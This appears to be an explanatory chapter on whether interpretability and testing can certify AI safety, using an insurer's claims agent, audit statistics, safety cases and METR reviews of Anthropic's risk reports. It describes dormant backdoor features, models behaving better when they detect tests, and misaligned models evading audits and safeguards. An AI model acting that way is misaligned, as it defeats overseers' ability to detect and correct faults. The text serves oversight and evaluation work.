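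A host also loses the safeguards that a developer runs around its own service, and anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards built into the model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, which releases its model Beam openly, acknowledged this risk in November. With help from outside evaluators, Reflection rated Beam's added risk as "limited" in all four categories it assessed. These ratings are the developer's judgement and cover severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a host would still have to test how Beam handles the host's own tasks.

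The running costs depend on volume. Eight rented processors at $3 an hour each cost about $210,000 a year. The insurer's 20,000 documents a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would cost about $22,000 a year through an API that charged $3 per million tokens, not counting the model's replies. Hosting also requires engineers and someone who can use the access it provides.

For routine home claims, the insurer would probably do better with an API, a fixed model version and a decision process it can explain from its own records. Its contract should require the developer to keep the model's full reasoning for a set period and examine it after a serious incident. Hosting a model is easier to justify when the organisation must be able to reproduce a decision years later, cannot send its data to a supplier, or already employs people who can investigate a model's internals.

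## Can understanding a model certify that it is safe?

The insurer's risk committee has to decide about the £10,000 limit, regardless of whether the insurer hosts its model or calls one through an API. Suppose auditors examine the claims agent for a month with every tool they can get, and report finding no serious fault. The committee would like to treat that report as a certificate that the agent is safe.

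It is easier to show that a model has a fault than to show that it doesn't. If the auditors find one reproducible case in which the agent pays an invoice it has classified as forged, the agent has that fault, however well it behaves elsewhere. If they examine 10,000 invoices and find no such case, the fault may still appear on the next invoice, or in a part of the computation that their tools don't reach. They can rule it out only if their search covered every place where it could be.

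For example, Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cybersecurity tests that had reached the internet and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and that the agents overlooked a set. Staff came across this set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident. They could not have known from the first scan's results that anything was missing.

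### What certification means

Here, certifying a system means stating that a particular failure happens no more often than a given rate under given conditions, based on evidence that would very probably have exposed a higher rate. Someone could in principle certify that "this version of the agent wrongly pays more than £1,000 on fewer than one home claim in a million", but not that "the agent is safe", which specifies neither the failure nor the conditions. Weaker evidence only changes how probable a fault seems, but it can still be useful because committees routinely act on probabilities.

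Other industries use their understanding of a system to certify levels of safety they could never test directly. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer flies a prototype for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from what the parts are, how often each one fails and which failures can happen together. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation requires a complete list of parts and good reason to think that their failures are independent, and nobody has either for a language model.

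*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Certifying that a model is safe requires the ability to predict its behaviour, but most of the field's successes so far have served other practical goals, such as tracing Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training examples.

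### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 5% of models like the insurer's have a serious fault, and that the audit detects 80% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. The audit passes 10 of the faulty models and 855 of the sound ones, so the chance that a model has a fault after a clean result is

10 / (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2%

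The answer depends heavily on how many faults the audit detects:

| Share of faulty models detected | Faulty models passed | Sound models passed | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35 | 855 | 3.9% |
| 80% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 98% | 1 | 855 | 0.1% |

If an audit that detects 30% of faults finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls only from 5% to 3.9%. But nobody knows the detection rate, since rates measured on planted faults may not apply to real ones. Auditors who think their rate is between 30% and 80% can tell the committee only that the remaining chance of a fault is between 1.2% and 3.9%.

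The starting figure of 5% is also a guess. If 30% of such models were faulty, 60 faulty models and 630 sound ones would pass the audit with an 80% detection rate, so a model that passed would have an 8.7% chance of being faulty. Two committee members who start with different estimates can therefore accept the same audit and still disagree about the limit.

A flag from this audit is also weak evidence at first. The audit flags 40 faulty models and 95 sound ones, so a flagged model is still more likely to be sound than faulty. But investigators can replay the flagged case with something changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, until they know whether the fault is real, whereas they can follow up a clean result only by searching somewhere else.

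### Three million claims

The committee could set aside the question of hidden faults and just count failures. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each claim, and the claims are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* clean results:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

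If an insurer's agent processes *n* documents without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. Three hundred documents without a failure give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. To show that the agent fails on fewer than one document in a million, the insurer needs about three million documents without a failure. At 20,000 documents a day that takes 150 days, and someone has to check every result. If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the insurer needs nearly three more months without another failure to reach the same bound.

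Tests usually support a weaker bound on the failure rate than their size suggests. If a testing team makes a million claims by changing the names and dates in 1,000 templates, and the agent treats all versions of a template alike, the team has run closer to 1,000 trials than a million, and the bound is about 0.3%. The bound also rises if the checkers miss some failures. If they catch only 80%, three million apparently clean results support a bound of 1.25 in a million.

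The trials must also resemble the use that the certificate covers. A model may behave better when it detects a test, and a fraudster will choose documents that the agent handles badly. The insurer can use five months of past post to estimate how often the agent fails on ordinary claims, but not how often it will fail when someone has spent a week looking for its weaknesses.

### Two models that no test can tell apart

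For some faults, even an unlimited number of trials would not help. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove this by constructing a pair of models. The sound model gives an input *x* the score *s*(*x*). The compromised model gives it

*s′*(*x*) = *s*(*x*) + *W* · *v*(*x*)

where *v* is a feature of the input that is zero in every test case and *W* is a large weight. On the tests the extra term is always zero, so the two models give the same outputs. Their accuracy is the same, and so is any other measure that someone could calculate from the inputs, outputs and correct answers. In use, *v* is sometimes 1, and the compromised model then gets those cases wrong. For the insurer, *v* might be a reference number that makes the agent approve any invoice carrying it, put there by somebody who tampered with the training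 data.

A monitor that has only the test results flags the compromised model exactly as often as the sound one, so it does no better than chance. Shakhovska and colleagues present the pair as proof that such cases can exist, and do not claim that deployed models usually contain a feature of this kind. They also show that the problem remains when *v* is merely very rare in the tests. The two models' test results then differ slightly, but the difference shrinks towards zero as *v* gets rarer.

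Their remedy is to certify a model's explanations separately from its predictions. They measure how sensitive the model is to each feature and compare this with a reference profile. The model qualifies for a given set of operating conditions *ω* only if both measures are high enough:

*C*(*ω*) ≥ 1 − *α* and *F*(*ω*) ≥ 1 − *β*

Here *C* measures the reliability of the predictions and *F* the match between the explanations, while *α* and *β* are the shortfalls the certifier will tolerate. In experiments on fairly simple models, such as linear classifiers and decision trees, predictions failed first when the data drifted away from the training data. Explanations failed first when data was scarce or the model had been compressed. A host that compresses a model's weights to save memory could therefore keep its accuracy but no longer be able to rely on earlier explanations of it.

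The theorem means that an API customer's own tests can never certify a model against a fault of this kind. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest that someone with access to the internals certify the model instead, through audits at the developer, weights held in escrow or agreements with outside evaluators. One of their tools works without such access by comparing incoming data with earlier data and letting the model decline to answer when the two differ too much. This cut errors by 28% in their test.

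The theorem proves that looking inside is necessary for catching these faults, but not that it is sufficient. In a linear model, the weight *W* is visible even while *v* is zero. In a deep network, the tampered part may stay switched off until *v* appears, in which case it produces no activations during the tests and the model shows no sensitivity to it. Probes, lenses and activation readers examine what a model computes while processing a particular text, so they would miss this fault for the same reason the output tests do. The fault exists only in the weights, and nobody can yet read a frontier model's weights well enough to be sure of finding it. Nobody has a reference profile of a sound frontier model for comparison either.

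### What an explanation would have to cover

To certify that the agent will keep to the payment limit, an explanation would have to account for everything in the agent that could lead to an excessive payment. It is hard to say how much of the model that includes. If researchers understood 99.99% of the 3.3 million neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, about 330 would remain, and a dormant fault might involve only a few of them. The researchers would not have to explain those 330 if they could show that no output from them could change a payment by more than a harmless amount. But showing this also requires knowing how the rest of the model uses that output.

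The explanation also has to be correct. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. They mention an image model that learned to identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who looked only at the photographs that activated the relevant part would probably have called it a fish detector. That label would have worked on every photograph in the collection but failed on a fish in a river.

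Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for checking such claims, with five dimensions of evaluation and one protocol that combines them. They also list false confidence, based on partial or wrong understanding, as a risk of interpretability. Any standard should include two causal tests. A mechanism is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops when researchers disable the mechanism, and it is sufficient if the behaviour survives when they disable everything else. The difference matters for safety because removing a sufficient mechanism may not stop the behaviour. If researchers remove one mechanism for splitting payments but the model has a second that does the same job, the agent will go on splitting payments, even though the account of the first mechanism was accurate.

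Finally, a certificate covers only the version the certifier examined. After any fine-tuning or change to the system prompt or tools, the certifier would have to repeat the examination or show that the change could not affect the conclusion. If an examination takes three months and the supplier replaces the model every two months, customers who follow the updates will always be running an uncertified model.

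### Proofs about a small model

Understanding a model can produce a guarantee about its behavior if the model is small enough. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer to pick the largest number from a short list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, and a computer can try them all. This proves how accurate the model is but doesn't explain how it works. Trying every list also quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer, because there are more than a billion billion possible lists of ten numbers.

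A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. The attention step gives most of its weight to the largest number, and the output step copies that number. The researchers calculate how much attention could go to the smaller numbers in the worst case, and how far that could distort the final scores. If the right answer still scores highest, they have proved the model correct on a class of lists without running it on any of them. They tried 102 proof strategies and checked that the approach carried over to 151 models trained from different random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee.

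Any account of a mechanism simplifies it and leaves some error, and a proof has to assume that all the errors push in the worst direction. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points and each simplified part could be wrong by 0.5. With four parts, the total error is at most 2 and the proof succeeds, but with 80 parts it could reach 40 and the proof fails. If the errors were random, they would usually add up to only about 4.5 and the model would usually be right, but researchers couldn't prove it without finding some structure in the errors. Gross and colleagues identified this accumulation of error as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for a frontier model.

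A proof also needs an exact statement of what it proves. "The output is the largest number in the list" is exact, but no formula defines a forged invoice or a misleading letter. The insurer could state precisely that no payment may exceed £1,000 without approval, but ordinary software can enforce that rule, so this is where the agent least needs a proof about its language model.

### Nanda's case against high reliability

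Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that neither interpretability nor black-box testing would lead to highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability. He once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to reach high reliability. The usual argument for that belief is that a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but faking its own computation would be much harder.

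Nanda thinks this argument holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no record of what a model really computes to measure their progress against. A model may also contain many messy rules for special cases alongside the tidy mechanisms that researchers tend to publish. Nanda doesn't know whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model, 99% or 99.99%. A capable model might learn to compute in ways that the tools can't decipher. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but says that failing to show this is little evidence that the model is aligned.

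He is not certain about this, partly because large numbers of AI systems might one day do the research. His claim also concerns systems much more intelligent than people, and he expects the powerful systems that come before them to be far easier to evaluate and control. The argument therefore doesn't rule out certifying a narrow property of an insurer's claims agent. It counts against Amodei's goal for 2027 if "reliably detect most model problems" means anything close to certification. But a tool could detect most problems and still fall far short of 99.9%.

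Nanda's own answer is to combine several imperfect methods, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose the committee orders a second audit with the same error rates as the first, a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If the two audits make their mistakes independently, the models that pass both are

faulty: 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2

sound: 950 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 770

and the chance of a fault falls to 2/772, or about 0.26%. The price is that one audit or the other wrongly flags 19% of the sound models.

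How much a second audit helps depends on how independent its mistakes are from the first audit's. If it misses 60% of the faults that the first one missed, six faulty models pass both, and a model that passes both has about a 0.8% chance of being faulty. If it misses all of them, ten faulty models pass, and the second audit's only effect is to reject more sound models. A weak tool can therefore be more useful than a strong one that misses the same faults as the first audit. For example, a tool that detects only 30% of faults, but makes its mistakes independently, would reduce the ten to seven.

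Evaluation awareness can mislead every method that examines the model during the same test, which can cause them to miss the same faults. Planted faults can show how often this happens, though not the true detection rate. Suppose two audits each miss 20 of 100 planted faults. If their misses were independent, about four faults would be missed by both. If both miss the same 12, the committee should not multiply their error rates.

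### Building in steps that people can check

Another response is to build models that are easier to check, rather than try to explain finished ones. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that tools applied after training cannot make an agent safe, because they explain its behaviour but provide no systematic way to correct it before the agent acts. Yang wants a model's computation to pass through several checkpoints that hold human-readable values. Later computation would depend on those values, so changing one would have a predictable effect. In Yang's customer-service example, one checkpoint holds a refund amount, which a person or program can inspect and change before anything leaves the company.

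The proposal is attractive for certification because a rule about a readable value is much easier to verify than a claim about billions of weights. But a reviewer who reads a £300 refund at a checkpoint still can't tell whether the customer is owed that amount, because the figure comes from a neural network that nobody can read. Yang accepts that existing systems of this kind are small and limited to particular tasks, and that nobody knows how to build a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose model. Yang also claims that developers usually discard interpretability tools at deployment, but this overlooks the probes that Google and Anthropic run on live traffic.

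### How a safety case uses partial evidence

Developers have to decide whether to release models long before any of this is ready, and some now set out their reasons in something close to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), frontier developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. That expectation doesn't extend to companies that build products on someone else's model, so the insurer would have to write its own safety case.

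A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones, each with its own evidence, so no single piece has to certify the model. Suppose the insurer's software stops all payments for the day once the agent has paid £50,000, and staff would notice a serious fault within five days. A fault could then cost at most £250,000. If the chance of a fault after the audit is 1.2%, the expected loss is at most £3,000, and at 3.9% it is at most £9,750. The committee can probably accept either figure without knowing how good the auditors are, but it does need to know that the daily cap works, which an engineer can test.

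Frontier developers face the harder version of the problem, because they are concerned with catastrophes that no daily cap would contain. In the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company rests its argument on eight claims. Six of them concern four kinds of misalignment:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful Anthropic thinks it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
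|---|---|---|
| Already known | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, and present only in some contexts | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Low risk | No separate claim |

The other two claims, which support all the rest, are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has thought of the threats that matter.

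Interpretability could contribute to the third row, where Anthropic has to argue that a fault it has never seen is very unlikely to exist. Anthropic offers four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these particular models, and its assessment of their alignment. For the second and third, it concludes only that pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on combining the reasons, which works only if no single cause could make them all wrong. One possible common cause, which Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations, is that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. If earlier models also behaved well because they recognised tests, Anthropic's experience with them and its assessment of the new ones would be misleading in the same way.

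The two columns of the table are not independent either. A pervasively misaligned model would have got through Anthropic's alignment assessment undetected, and a model that can do this is probably better than average at getting past safeguards too. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that the model is pervasively misaligned, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop such a model. Multiplying 2% by the remaining 40% gives a 0.8% chance that the model is misaligned and gets past the safeguards. But the 40% should be higher, unless Anthropic's estimate already allows for this dependence.

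A safety case also depends on facts about how a company operates. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in the same report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with the models. No study of Claude's activations would have revealed this, because the fault was not in Claude. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. A safety case can record this gradual loss of confidence, whereas a certificate can only be valid or withdrawn.

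### METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, so it matters who checks the argument. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's safety cases during 2026. In March, METR (2026) examined the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. It considered several of the report's supporting claims weak.

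That is a reasonable kind of evidence, but it can be fragile, because a record with no known incidents supports a low estimate only to the extent that somebody has looked for them. The fourth cybersecurity incident had already happened in January, but nobody knew until August. It involved an early version of the model in a test, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about the released version.

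METR was more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research and development, which covers the risk of models taking over the work of improving AI. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion, because it missed the possibility of models greatly speeding up research without fully automating it. Better evidence for the same claims would not have fixed this, because Anthropic had set out to rule out too narrow an event.

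The terms of these reviews vary a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Reviewers who see only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they have to take most of the evidence on trust.

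METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive unpublished data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to thezvi's summary, METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

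A safety case needs a sound argument even if its conclusion is right, because the risk could be low for a reason that has little to do with the argument. For instance, the models may not yet be capable of causing a catastrophe. That reason weakens as models become more capable, and the developer will then have to depend on the parts of its safety case that the reviewers found inadequate. An early-warning threshold is supposed to give the developer time to repair those parts, so a disagreement about whether the models have already crossed it is serious even though both sides agree that the risk is low.
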